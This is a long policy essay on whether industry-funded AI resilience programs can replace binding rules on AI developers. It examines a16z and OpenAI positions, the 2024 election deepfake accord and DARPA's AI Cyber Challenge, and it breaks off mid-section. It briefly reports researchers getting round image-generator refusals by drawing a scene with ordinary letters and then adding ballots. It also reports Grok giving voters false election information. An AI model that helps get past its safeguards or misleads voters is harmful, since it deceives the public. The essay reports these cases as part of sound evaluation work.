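# Industry-Funded Defensive Programs and the Claim That Resilience Can Replace Rules on AI Developers

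## What companies and their allies say about resilience

People can misuse AI systems to break into computers, deceive voters or design dangerous pathogens. Governments and companies can address this danger by placing duties on the firms that build the AI or by strengthening the likely targets of an attack. AI companies, their investors and their trade associations now put considerable emphasis on the second approach, which they call resilience, and several have funded resilience programs. Some argue that a well-defended society has little or no need for binding rules on AI developers.

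Resilience is society's capacity to prevent, withstand and recover from harm by strengthening potential targets, no matter who has the AI. Upstream rules are binding duties on AI developers before or at release, such as testing, safeguards and limits on access.

If a water utility's control software has a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could use), fixing it is an example of resilience. The fix protects the utility regardless of which AI model an attacker has, if any. An upstream rule would apply to the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given time). Before release, the developer would have to test whether the model can find and use such flaws, and restrict access if it can.

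In biology, resilience includes early detection of outbreaks, protective equipment, cleaner indoor air, and vaccines and drugs that doctors can deploy quickly. The corresponding rule on AI developers would require them to check whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and to build in safeguards before releasing the model to the public.

Resilience measures can be mandatory. For example, a legislature can require companies that make DNA to order to screen those orders for dangerous sequences. This rule applies to the DNA supplier, and it works whichever AI the customer used. The dispute over upstream rules is specifically about duties on AI developers.

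Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, gathered views from more than 50 experts and found that they could not entirely agree on what "resilience" means. Backup specialists used it to mean restoring a system after an AI agent had corrupted it, while governance teams meant proof for regulators. *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, uses the term differently again. It lists auditing regimes for frontier AI under the heading "Building a Resilient Society", and these are upstream rules on developers if the audits are compulsory. A company that praises resilience may therefore be asking for some of the rules that others want resilience to replace.

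### Two claims

The substitution claim is that resilience makes upstream rules unnecessary. The complement claim is weaker: society needs resilience alongside upstream rules.

People on both sides can accept the main argument for resilience, that a rule on one developer does nothing about a model somebody else has already published. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the usual example in a February 2026 speech in New Delhi, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026). He said that highly capable biology models will be openly available and could help people create new pathogens, so society as a whole needs a defence. This shows that rules on the leading companies are not enough. It is much harder to show that resilience can replace those rules, because that requires showing that they add too little to justify their burden once the defences exist.

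### Investors and trade associations

The plainest claim that resilience can replace rules comes from Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that backs AI start-ups. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that big AI companies should be free to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can", so long as they do not capture their regulators. To counter misuse, he wanted governments and private firms to use AI to "maximize society's defensive capabilities". Fortune (2023) reported that he gave fake AI-generated content as an example of a harm that people could fight with AI. The magazine also noted that OpenAI's Sam Altman was then recommending licences for AI systems above a certain level of capability.

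Andreessen considered five common fears about AI. He rejected four but accepted the fifth, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. He opposed restrictions on what AI may produce partly because, he argued, any framework for suppressing the worst content on social media soon grows to cover much more. In his annotations to the essay, the writer Alan Jacobs replied that the possible abuse of a thing is no argument against its use, or else "we could have no laws at all".

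Others at the firm also oppose upstream rules, but for different reasons. Casado (2024), a partner there, asked for AI policy based on evidence rather than "existential angst", three months after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large models. A month later, Perault (2025) gave the fullest version of the firm's position in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. He argued that law has always dealt with how people use a technology. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the courts punish the attacker, and no legislature writes a code for making hammers. Congress did not regulate the basic protocols of the internet either. He wrote that rules on development would also favour large companies, because they can pay dozens of lawyers and engineers to comply and a start-up cannot. He added that existing law already covers fraud and civil rights violations committed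 with AI, and that prosecutors may need training and money where enforcement is weak.

Perault opposes upstream rules, but he would replace them mainly with punishment rather than resilience. Punishment deters people the police can identify and reach. It does much less against a criminal group sheltered by a hostile state, and no court can compensate the victims of a pandemic. Against such harms, his argument would also need strong defences, and he did not say where they would come from.

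The firm has since softened. In a16z's podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, Perault, Casado and a colleague asked policymakers to concentrate on harmful uses until they better understand AI's marginal risks, meaning the danger that AI adds to what people could already do. Their claim is conditional, so evidence of added danger would undo it. The firm sent lawmakers nine proposals in December 2025, the week after President Trump signed an order against state AI laws, according to The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress*. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* would have a federal office test AI for abilities that matter to national security, such as help with biological weapons or the evasion of human control. It would also have developers of the more powerful models disclose who built the model, when they released it,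 what period its training data covers, what it is for and its terms of use. The disclosure requirement would be an upstream rule, but a limited one, because none of these facts concerns safety.

On cyberattacks, the roadmap is closer to Andreessen's essay. The firm wrote that federal law must "empower, not hamstring" the defensive use of AI. It reasoned that AI creates no new net risk because it helps attackers and defenders alike. But in the same passage it warned that AI could let many more groups attack critical infrastructure, including people with little technical skill. Equal help to both sides leaves the risk unchanged only if the number of attackers stays the same and defenders adopt AI as fast as attackers do, which a small utility with no security staff may be unable to do.

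Trade associations have mostly fought particular bills. In May 2025 the Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, the Business Software Alliance and others wrote to New York's legislative leaders about a bill on frontier models. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025) quoted their main objection, to a "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime". The bill became law as the RAISE Act, and in January 2026 one of the signatories, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, asked the legislature to improve it, describing the act as a concerning path for the state (CCIA 2026). The letter opposed requiring testing and safeguards before release, but it would be a stretch to read it as claiming that resilience can replace all upstream rules.

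In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that also separates the use of AI from its development. According to Insurance Journal (2026), it would bar states from requiring tests of models before release but let them regulate how people use AI. TechNet, an association of technology executives, welcomed the draft as a step towards clear national rules, and its president said that Americans rightly want safeguards, transparency and accountability in AI development. So trade groups disagree about whether developers should have duties, but they more widely prefer that states not write those duties.

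### OpenAI before June 2026

AI developers have generally gone less far than their investors. The closest OpenAI has come to arguing that resilience can replace rules is *AI progress and recommendations* (6 November 2025), which called for an "AI resilience ecosystem" modelled on cybersecurity. OpenAI argued that encryption, standards, monitoring and emergency response teams together, rather than any single policy or company, had reduced the internet's risks to a level society could live with. It also asked for "minimal additional regulatory burdens" on most developers, on open-source models and on almost all uses of the AI then available.

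OpenAI made an exception to this request for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) that arrived too fast for society to adapt. In that case it expected ordinary regulation to achieve little, and proposed working closely with the executive branches and safety institutes of several countries. It added that nobody should deploy a superintelligent system without being able to control it. The statement therefore comes close to saying that resilience can replace rules on developers for the models of 2025, but it leaves open the form of public control for later ones.

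A week later the press reported that OpenAI had led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, a start-up working against AI-enabled biological weapons; OECD's *OpenAI Invests in Red Queen Bio to Counter AI-Enabled Bioweapon Threats* (2025) collects the coverage. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that more technology is among the best ways to mitigate the risk. Taken literally, "among" leaves room for rules, so the remark is compatible with either claim. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* qualifies the idea, stating that biodefence is not a technology problem alone and pointing to public health institutions, laboratories and emergency management.

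Altman's speech in New Delhi was the clearest early statement of the claim that resilience complements rules on developers. He called resilience "a core safety strategy" but added that it was not the only one, since OpenAI would still have to build safe systems. He also said that the world obviously and urgently needed regulation or safeguards, as it had for other powerful technologies, and suggested an international body like the one that inspects nuclear energy. AFP headlined its report *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026).

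When OpenAI published economic and social proposals in April, critics in Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) called the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". A company gives up nothing by calling for regulation in general, and up to that point the critics could fairly ask which duties OpenAI would accept.

### Zaremba's essay on fire and electricity

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, became head of AI resilience at the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit arm, in March 2026. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) announced the appointment and listed three areas of work: children, biosecurity and the safety of AI models. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*, published on 1 June, explained the thinking behind the program and added cybersecurity as a fourth area.

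Zaremba argues from the history of fire and electricity. People used fire to cook, but it also burned down cities, and over time they developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, fire departments and building codes. After Thomas Edison's Pearl Street Station began to light Manhattan in 1882, there were fires, electrocutions and public panic. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, an independent testing body called Underwriters Laboratories, and a standard for safe wiring called the National Electrical Code all helped. Zaremba wrote that AI needs similar layers of protection, but that society has only years to build them, compared with decades for electricity and millennia for fire. The early OpenAI team had thought that a good outcome depended mainly on alignment, the technical work of making AI systems act as people intend. Zaremba still considers that work critical but now sees it as one part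 of the problem.

His own examples are evidence against replacing rules with resilience. Building codes add resilience by strengthening the thing that burns, but they have legal force where a city adopts them, and an inspector can stop people from moving into a building that breaks them. The electrical examples are stronger evidence, since Underwriters Laboratories tests products before they go on sale, which is much closer to testing an AI model before release than to installing a hydrant. Fire has no manufacturer, so protection had to go into buildings and fire brigades. Electricity came from companies that built generators and appliances, and a regulator could put duties on those companies, as it could on the companies that make AI models.

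Zaremba also included model safety among his four areas. He wants independent institutions to evaluate models and public infrastructure to verify that companies deploy them safely. His essay ends with "No general purpose technology ever made itself safe." He did not ask for a law requiring developers to submit to evaluation. The essay is equally consistent with the complement claim and with a purely voluntary system. Zaremba gives no reason to think that upstream rules are unnecessary.

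Zaremba came closer to that position in an interview with Heath (2026), *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*. "There is no way to align fire," he said. "We need to be resilient to the outcomes." Heath took "resilience" to imply that AI's advance is inevitable and that society must withstand it. But defence is not the only option, because developers train their models and can change them. Zaremba's own program exists partly to fund research on how to do that safely.

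### Companies that fund defence and ask for rules

On 2 June, the day after Zaremba's essay, OpenAI named duties that it would accept. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, evaluate the most capable models before public release. Large developers would also hire independent auditors every year, report serious safety incidents, secure unreleased models against theft and face enforceable consequences for not complying. The last of the blueprint's three parts covers resilience, which it explicitly presents as a complement to strong institutions, describing these as "necessary, but they are not sufficient". OpenAI takes the same approach on a smaller scale in its cybersecurity action plan, where it wants to get advanced tools to trusted defenders quickly while keeping safeguards and monitoring against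 misuse.

The rules in the blueprint are weaker than the list suggests. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Federal law would also displace state laws on the same risks. In its critique, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI: A Markup*, the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that Congress could displace state law quickly, but the evaluation methods and qualified auditors the plan depends on do not yet exist. There might then be a period with no working state or federal rules. The country would be relying on resilience and the companies' own restraint, as the substitution claim recommends, without anyone having had to argue for it. Eight days later, Anthropic, another developer that pays for defensive work, proposed that government should be able to block or reverse a deployment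 that fails its tests.

OpenAI became more supportive of binding regulation over the summer. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, called for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation. He restated OpenAI's support for state laws including California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and endorsed four more Californian bills, one of them on screening DNA orders. He wrote that the industry's own standards would complement binding federal rules, not replace them. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills and had reconsidered after a recent jump in AI capabilities. OpenAI's request for minimal burdens, made ten months earlier, had applied to the models of that time, so the company can say that its view changed because the technology did. The change also shows that an exemption based on current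 capabilities may soon be outdated.

### From a pledge to a fall in harm

To judge whether resilience protects anyone, one has to trace each contribution from the promise to the result rather than rely on statements, because a contribution can stop at any point along the way.

Suppose an AI company promises a water utility free use of a model that finds software flaws. The company has now *pledged* access. It has *disbursed* that access when the utility receives a working account. The protection is *delivered* only when the utility's staff have used the model, found a real flaw, obtained a fix from the software's supplier and installed it. Most of the human labour comes in this last stage, and the AI company may pay for none of it.

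The hardest part to establish is whether the program reduced harm, meaning that attackers succeeded less often or did less damage than they would have done without it. A year with few successful attacks may be luck, and break-ins can rise even while a defence is working, because attackers also acquire better AI. Lehane cited a colleague's phrase, the "defenders window", for the limited period in which defenders can use frontier AI before powerful means of attack become widespread. A fix that arrives after that period may be too late.

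Two features of corporate giving make the early stages look bigger than they are. Much of it is *credits*, free use of a company's own AI models, which are counted at list price and included in the announced total even if no one uses them. A company that pledged $10 million in credits and spent 30 cents on computing for each dollar of list price would spend $3 million if recipients used every credit and $1.5 million if they used half. The announced figure would be $10 million either way. A recipient who would otherwise have bought the service does save the list price, but that price doesn't measure what the company gives up or how much protection results.

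The other feature is *additionality*, the part of a contribution that would not have happened anyway for commercial reasons. A developer that sells security tools learns a great deal by trying its model on real software. An investor in a biodefence start-up receives shares, which may gain value. Lehane himself described strong safeguards as part of the infrastructure that AI needs for widespread adoption, and OpenAI earns its money from adoption. A flaw repaired for commercial reasons is still repaired, but the repair is a weak reason to leave developers without rules, because a company with a commercial motive to do the work would probably do it under the rules as well.

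## The 2024 accord on deceptive AI in elections

On 16 February 2024, twenty technology companies promised at the Munich Security Conference to act against AI-generated fakes meant to deceive voters. Others joined later, bringing the total to 27. The signatories included AI developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, social media platforms such as TikTok and X, and the chip designer Arm. The pledge was voluntary and ran until the end of 2024.

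A pledge like this can work as a defence by getting companies to take steps that are useful only in combination. Suppose somebody uses an image generator to make a picture of a candidate taking a bribe and posts it on a social network. The generator's developer can attach a hidden tag to the file recording that AI made the picture, but voters benefit only if the social network reads the tag and shows a label. Neither company has much reason to act alone, and a joint pledge gives each some assurance that the other will act too.

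A pledge also puts the companies' reputations at risk. Journalists, legislators and customers can hold a broken promise against a company, so the penalty is embarrassment rather than a fine, but they first have to find out what the company did.

Some of the promises concerned safeguards on the developers' own models, so they amounted to voluntary versions of rules on developers. Others, such as teaching voters to recognise fakes, were strictly resilience measures. The accord's record is therefore evidence of both how far companies restrain their models without a law and how well they protect voters from the fakes that get past those safeguards.

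### What the companies promised

The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covered convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that faked the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other key people in an election, or that misled voters about when, where and how to vote. It did not cover text, research models, or products meant mainly for businesses.

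The signatories made eight commitments:

1. develop technology that identifies AI-generated images or certifies where content came from
2. assess their AI models for the risk of deceptive election content
3. try to detect such content on their platforms
4. respond to what they detect, for example by adding context or labels
5. share good practice and tools with one another
6. tell the public how they deal with such content
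7. keep consulting civil society groups and academics
8. support public education and society's resilience to fakes.

The accord's wording was loose. Companies would be "seeking to detect" fakes and "working toward" tagging content, so a company that tried and failed could still say it had kept its word. Many of the specific actions were only examples of what a company might do. The accord included no measures of progress and no deadline except the end of the year. It required no regular reports, gave no outsider the right to check compliance, and set no penalty for doing nothing. The signatories also acknowledged that no combination of technical tools could fully remove the risk.

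*Elon Musk's Grok Spreads False Election Information* (Clapman, 2024) reported that after President Biden withdrew from the race in July 2024, the chatbot Grok falsely told users of X that Vice President Kamala Harris could not replace him at the top of the Democratic ticket. X had signed the accord, but the accord omitted text and so did not cover Grok's written answers.

### Speed against enforcement

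The signatories' best argument was that they could act in time. More than 40 countries were to vote in 2024, and the US presidential election was less than nine months away. No legislature could have passed a law covering all of those elections, while the companies could start at once and act across borders. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, explained the companies' reasoning in a statement quoted in Interface's *Can AI companies stop AI from interfering in the 2024 US elections* (2024): "AI didn't create election deception, but we must ensure it doesn't help deception flourish."

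The accord's vague wording and lack of binding requirements probably helped win over such a varied group of companies, according to an Associated Press report published by PBS, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said each company "quite rightly has its own set of content policies". A stricter text might have drawn far fewer signatures, which matters because hidden tags become less useful with every platform that ignores them.

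Critics answered that nobody could enforce the promises or measure progress on them. The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute at New York University, objected that the accord did not cover AI-generated text and noted that Meta and Stability AI, both signatories, were still giving away models that anyone could run without supervision. It added that half of the companies had made much the same promises to the Biden administration the previous summer.

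The accord also added little because some companies already had related policies. Meta, TikTok and Google already required users to disclose realistic AI-generated posts, according to OPB's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024), and OpenAI already barred the use of its tools for political campaigning. Some of what companies later reported under the accord would have happened without it.

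The need to act quickly is a fair reason for having no statutory penalties in February 2024, but a poor one for having no reporting. The Brennan Center had asked for monthly reports on, among other things, the staff and money assigned to the work and the amount of AI content removed. Companies could have agreed to that in Munich without waiting for legislation. Three months later, CyberScoop reported warnings from policymakers and researchers that they had seen too little concrete action.

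### What the companies reported

In September 2024 the signatories could describe their work on the accord's website, and the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024) collects 14 entries. The most substantial ones concern *provenance*, a record of where a file came from. Much of this work uses a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Software that follows the standard attaches signed information to a file, including whether AI made or edited it. Google's SynthID serves a similar purpose by hiding a watermark in the content itself.

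OpenAI reported adding C2PA information to every image from DALL·E 3, then its latest image model. TikTok had begun reading this information in May, and LinkedIn was showing it as a small icon. Google had extended SynthID to more of its tools. Meta had started labelling images from other companies' generators in May, but it announced in the same update that it was moving the label on content only edited with AI into a menu, where fewer users would see it.

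Other entries concerned safeguards and enforcement. OpenAI had trained its systems to refuse requests for images of real people and had disrupted several covert influence operations. ElevenLabs, which makes voice-cloning software, was blocking clones of major candidates' voices and could trace a recording to the account that made it. Microsoft had opened a portal where candidates and election authorities could report fakes of themselves.

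Several companies listed ordinary business activities. McAfee described a new deepfake detector that ran on certain new PCs. Nota, which sells AI tools to news organisations, reported signing up dozens of TV stations, newspapers and other outlets. LG AI Research listed an assistant for its group's employees, saying that it cites its sources. These products may be useful, but the companies had good commercial reasons to make them.

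Microsoft's education figures are large, but the company did not report whether anyone became better at spotting a fake. It had trained more than 4,700 people in 23 countries. It also reported that its awareness campaigns outside the United States had reached over 350 million people and produced almost three million "engagements", each of which may be no more than a click. That is fewer than one engagement for every hundred people reached.

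### The money attached

The accord included no request for money. The clearest financial contribution linked to it was the Societal Resilience Fund, which Microsoft and OpenAI launched in May 2024 with $2 million. The AI Elections Accord updates name four recipients: Older Adults Technology Services, a program of the American retirees' organisation AARP; International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy; the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit; and C2PA. OpenAI had joined C2PA's steering committee the same month, so some of the money went to a body that one of the donors helps run.

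OpenAI wrote that the fund "will support" education about AI, while Microsoft wrote that grants had already equipped the recipients to deliver training. At least some of the $2 million had therefore been paid out by September, but neither update gives the size of any grant or the number of people trained with it. The fund amounted to less than a twentieth of a cent for each of the more than four billion people who, according to the accord's preamble, lived in the countries voting that year, so it could only have been a small supplement to what the companies did with their own products.

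Google reported a larger sum, €25 million, in a letter to Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. The Brennan Center's 2025 assessment describes the money in one place as a contribution to the Global Fact Check Fund and in another as an investment in media literacy programs.

### How the Brennan Center scored the reports

The fullest review of the accord is the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It draws on three sets of company statements: replies to a letter that Warner sent in May 2024, the September updates, and replies to the Brennan Center's own request in December. It rates each company on each commitment as having met it, met it in part, or reported nothing or no progress, and keeps the best rating across the three sets. It leaves out commitments that made no sense for a company, such as content policies for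 Arm.

The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that it assumed good faith and accepted every company claim as true, without checking statements or figures against outside information. A rating of "met" therefore means that a company described enough specific actions, but it is not evidence that those actions worked or even took place.

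The ratings for public education depended heavily on how companies described their work. Google earned full marks for its letter to Warner, which listed election information panels, the €25 million and its support for fact-checkers. It earned only a partial rating for its September update, which mentioned support for media literacy in general terms. Anthropic's letter covered seven commitments but left out education, so the company received the lowest rating on that commitment.

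Even on these generous terms, the results were patchy. In response to Warner's letter, 85% of companies provided information, perhaps because they were reluctant to ignore a senator. Only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. The Center counted fewer than half as having posted an update on the accord's website, although the 14 entries there would be just over half. Companies that reported covered about two-thirds of the commitments on average. Only six answered all three times: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

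About two-thirds of the lowest ratings went to companies that had filed no report. Some of them may have done useful work without describing it, so the scores cannot show which commitments companies neglected in practice, except for transparency. Many signatories neglected that promise, which they could keep only by making their work public.

Partial ratings were common among the reports that companies did submit, because many answers lacked detail. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no specific method. Stability AI cited its membership in an industry group as proof of collaboration. Amazon (2025) sent the Brennan Center several paragraphs on security, testing and watermarks that did not mention elections.

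The Brennan Center concluded that voluntary commitments can encourage good practice but cannot replace enforceable regulation. It recommended that any future accord include common reporting standards and independent audits, paid for from a pool to which all signatories contribute. A voluntary pact could include these changes, and companies that expected to do well would have little reason to refuse them.

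### Deceptive AI in the 2024 elections

The public record of AI deception around the 2024 elections consists mostly of individual cases. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, fake audio of a leading candidate circulated. In Taiwan, a fake video showed the presidential frontrunner praising his opponents. In New Hampshire, voters received phone calls imitating President Biden's voice and telling them not to vote in the primary. All three cases came before the accord. Later in 2024, Russian actors used manipulated media to smear a candidate for US vice president.

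A reliable total would require platforms to publish how many fakes they found and removed. The Brennan Center had asked for this, but the accord did not demand it. Even those figures would miss fakes spread by other means. The New Hampshire calls, for example, went out over the telephone network, where no social media company could have labelled them.

Still, the damage seems to have been limited. The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed the result of any major election. Warner, who had pressed the companies hardest, wrote in 2026 that the Russian material and the Biden calls had largely failed to affect the elections meaningfully.

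It is unclear whether the accord deserves credit. Frazier (2025), in *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections*, credited AI labs and public policies with helping to safeguard the votes. *AI and elections*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, instead credits the public for staying sceptical of what it saw online. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence on generative AI and elections, lends that view some support by citing a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about AI-made fake content. Worried people may be harder to fool, though they may also come to doubt genuine recordings.

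Other explanations fit the calm year equally well. Propagandists can mislead people with a real photograph and a false caption, so they may not have needed AI. The tools of 2024 were also weaker than today's. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know, for instance, whether fakes made with signatories' tools spread less than other fakes. The companies did not publish the data for this comparison, and nobody can say how much deception the accord prevented, if any.

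### Whether platforms label AI content

Labelling is easier to test, because a researcher can post an AI-generated image and check whether the platform labels it. The online publication Indicator did this in October 2025 with 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool. The companies that responded did not dispute the findings and described labelling as a work in progress.

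Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made using Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

| Platform | AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about half |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

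Labelling depended heavily on which company had made the generator. *AI disclosure on social media*, from IPTC, a technical standards body for news media, reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI. Some images from Meta AI got a label on Instagram but not on LinkedIn, TikTok or YouTube. Meta marked its files differently from OpenAI, even though it sat on C2PA's steering committee. The accord was meant to solve this coordination problem, but more than a year after it ended, the companies had done so only for some pairs of generator and platform.

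A study by the research group AI Forensics examined the content users find when they search, rather than test posts. TikTok had labelled about half of the content that contained AI imagery. Instagram had labelled 23%, but the sample was only 13 posts, so that figure is very weak evidence.

These tests came after the accord had expired, so a poor result is not a breach of it. They were also easier than detecting real deception, because Indicator used mainstream tools and had no reason to hide that the images were artificial. Someone who wants to deceive voters can use a generator that adds no tag, or remove the tag. The Brennan Center said in 2024 that removing a C2PA tag takes seconds. A platform that labels 67% of posts like Indicator's will probably label a much smaller share of posts made to deceive.

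David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law on AI transparency, told Indicator that the results confirmed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". This judgment is too strong for LinkedIn and Pinterest, which label most of what they receive and have improved. It is easier to defend for Instagram, whose owner signed the accord and makes one of the generators.

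### The 2026 midterms

No joint pledge on elections replaced the accord when it ended. Just Security described its expiry as a chance for a more lasting approach, and reported that a Russian-linked campaign was already using AI-generated disinformation before Germany's February 2025 election. Some of the fakes in that year's American elections came from the candidates. Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) reported that a Republican in Virginia debated an AI version of his opponent, and that Andrew Cuomo's New York mayoral campaign briefly posted a deepfake attacking a rival.

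In March 2026 Sen. Mark R. Warner wrote to 17 companies. His office's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026) gives his view that the accord and similar efforts were imperfect and "no substitute for comprehensive federal legislation", but were among the only meaningful measures in place. In June, in Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), two dozen civil society groups asked companies to "commit, or re-commit" to the accord. They said several platforms had cut back their election programs over the previous year and a half.

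Companies published separate plans instead. OpenAI's had five parts, including watermarks, reliable voting information and help with cybersecurity, though CyberScoop noted in *OpenAI heralds cybersecurity, election interference safeguard plans for 2026 midterms* that some of it repackaged earlier announcements. Bernard (2026) compared the companies' plans in June in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*. OpenAI and Anthropic had both arranged to send voters to information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit. Meta's statement did not mention safeguards on its own AI models, Microsoft seemed to have issued no update since 2024, and xAI had no clear election policy. OpenAI also supported two federal bills on deceptive AI content, but Bernard observed that neither appeared to burden the companies whose models produce it.

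The Brennan Center tested the safeguards between February and August. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that all six chatbots tested on text refused to endorse false claims about elections, even under pressure. But every tool in the image test produced convincing fakes, including a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Refusals were also easy to get around. When asked for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, the video and image generator Runway drew the scene with ordinary letters, and Google's Gemini then added the ballots on request.

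Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, repeated the image tests on six generators in October and found that only OpenAI had made real improvements. ChatGPT now answered such requests with cartoons. Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. With no standing commitment in place, Google and Meta could weaken safeguards weeks before an election without breaking a promise. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms*, reported that senior lawmakers were complaining about this.

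Binding laws have also had problems. California now requires AI companies to put provenance data in the images they generate and to offer the public a free detection tool. In *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, Ahmed (2026) found that most chatbots still failed to recognise AI-generated images after the law took effect, because they did not check for this data. Mills (2026) reports in *Deepfake Laws Fracture as AI Giants Pledge Self-Regulation* that by September, federal courts had struck down deepfake laws in Montana, California and Hawaii as violations of free speech. A requirement to put provenance data in every AI-generated image may survive a court challenge that a ban on deceptive content would not, because it does not restrict any particular message.

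Newton (2026) reported in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* that the leading AI developers were running election "war rooms" by election day, 3 November. Such monitoring can catch things the accord never covered. In October, OpenAI announced that it had stopped an Iranian attempt to place almost 100 invented news stories, written with ChatGPT under the names of seven imaginary reporters. Legitimate outlets had already been fooled into publishing some of them.

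By 26 October, the tracking service NewsGuard had counted 32 false claims about the midterms, which appeared 432 times across 12 platforms, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). NewsGuard did not separate AI-made claims from the rest, so the count cannot show how much deception got past the companies' safeguards.

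## Company support for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) ran from 2023 to 2025 and paid teams to build software that finds and repairs vulnerabilities without human help. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, organised it, and ARPA-H, its counterpart for health, joined in March 2024. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the teams free use of their products. The contest left far more evidence of whether it protected anyone than the overlapping elections accord, which left little, because a government agency ran the contest, checked the entries and published the scores.

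The contest focused on open-source software, which anyone may read, copy and use for free. Volunteers write much of it, and hospitals, power plants and water systems depend on it. A flaw in one small component can expose thousands of organisations, yet each has little reason to pay to find it.

### How the contest worked

DARPA at first offered $18.5 million in prizes, according to MeriTalk, and later raised the sum to $29.5 million. It opened a separate track to bring in small firms (DARPA, 2023) and in March 2024 gave seven of them $1 million each to build their systems (DARPA, 2024).

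Forty-two teams competed in the semifinal in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The organisers had planted flaws in copies of well-known projects, including the Linux kernel and the web server Nginx. DARPA (2024) reported that the teams' systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 of them. The systems also found a real flaw in SQLite, a database engine that runs on billions of devices. The seven best teams won $2 million each and a place in the final, on condition that they release their systems as open-source software.

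For the final, the organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, because a language model might have learned about published ones during its training. The scored round lasted about 143 hours, and no team could touch its system during that time. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematic study of the contest, describe what each system had to do on its own:

1. Receive a program, either in full, with 12 hours to work on it, or with a recent change to inspect, with six hours.
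2. Find an input that makes the program crash or misbehave, which proves that the flaw is real.
3. Write a patch, rebuild the program, and check that the input no longer does damage and that the program still works.
4. Judge whether warnings from other security tools are correct, and link each proof to the matching patch and warning.

All seven systems combined language models with fuzzing, an older method that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one breaks it. The models read the code, helped create promising inputs and wrote patches.

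DARPA (2025) awarded up to two points for a proof and up to six for a patch, and both values fell steadily to half by the deadline. Linking a proof to its patch added half of their combined points if the link was right and subtracted the same amount if it was wrong. The organisers then multiplied the score for each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of submissions that were accurate.

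A system that submitted a proof and a patch halfway through the time allowed, and linked them correctly, earned 1.5 points for the proof, 4.5 for the patch and 3 for the link, or 9 in all. If half of its submissions on that challenge were inaccurate, a multiplier of 0.94 reduced the score to about 8.4. If four out of five were inaccurate, the multiplier was 0.59 and the score fell to about 5.3. Teams therefore lost few points for some failed experiments but many for flooding the organisers with guesses.

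### Who paid

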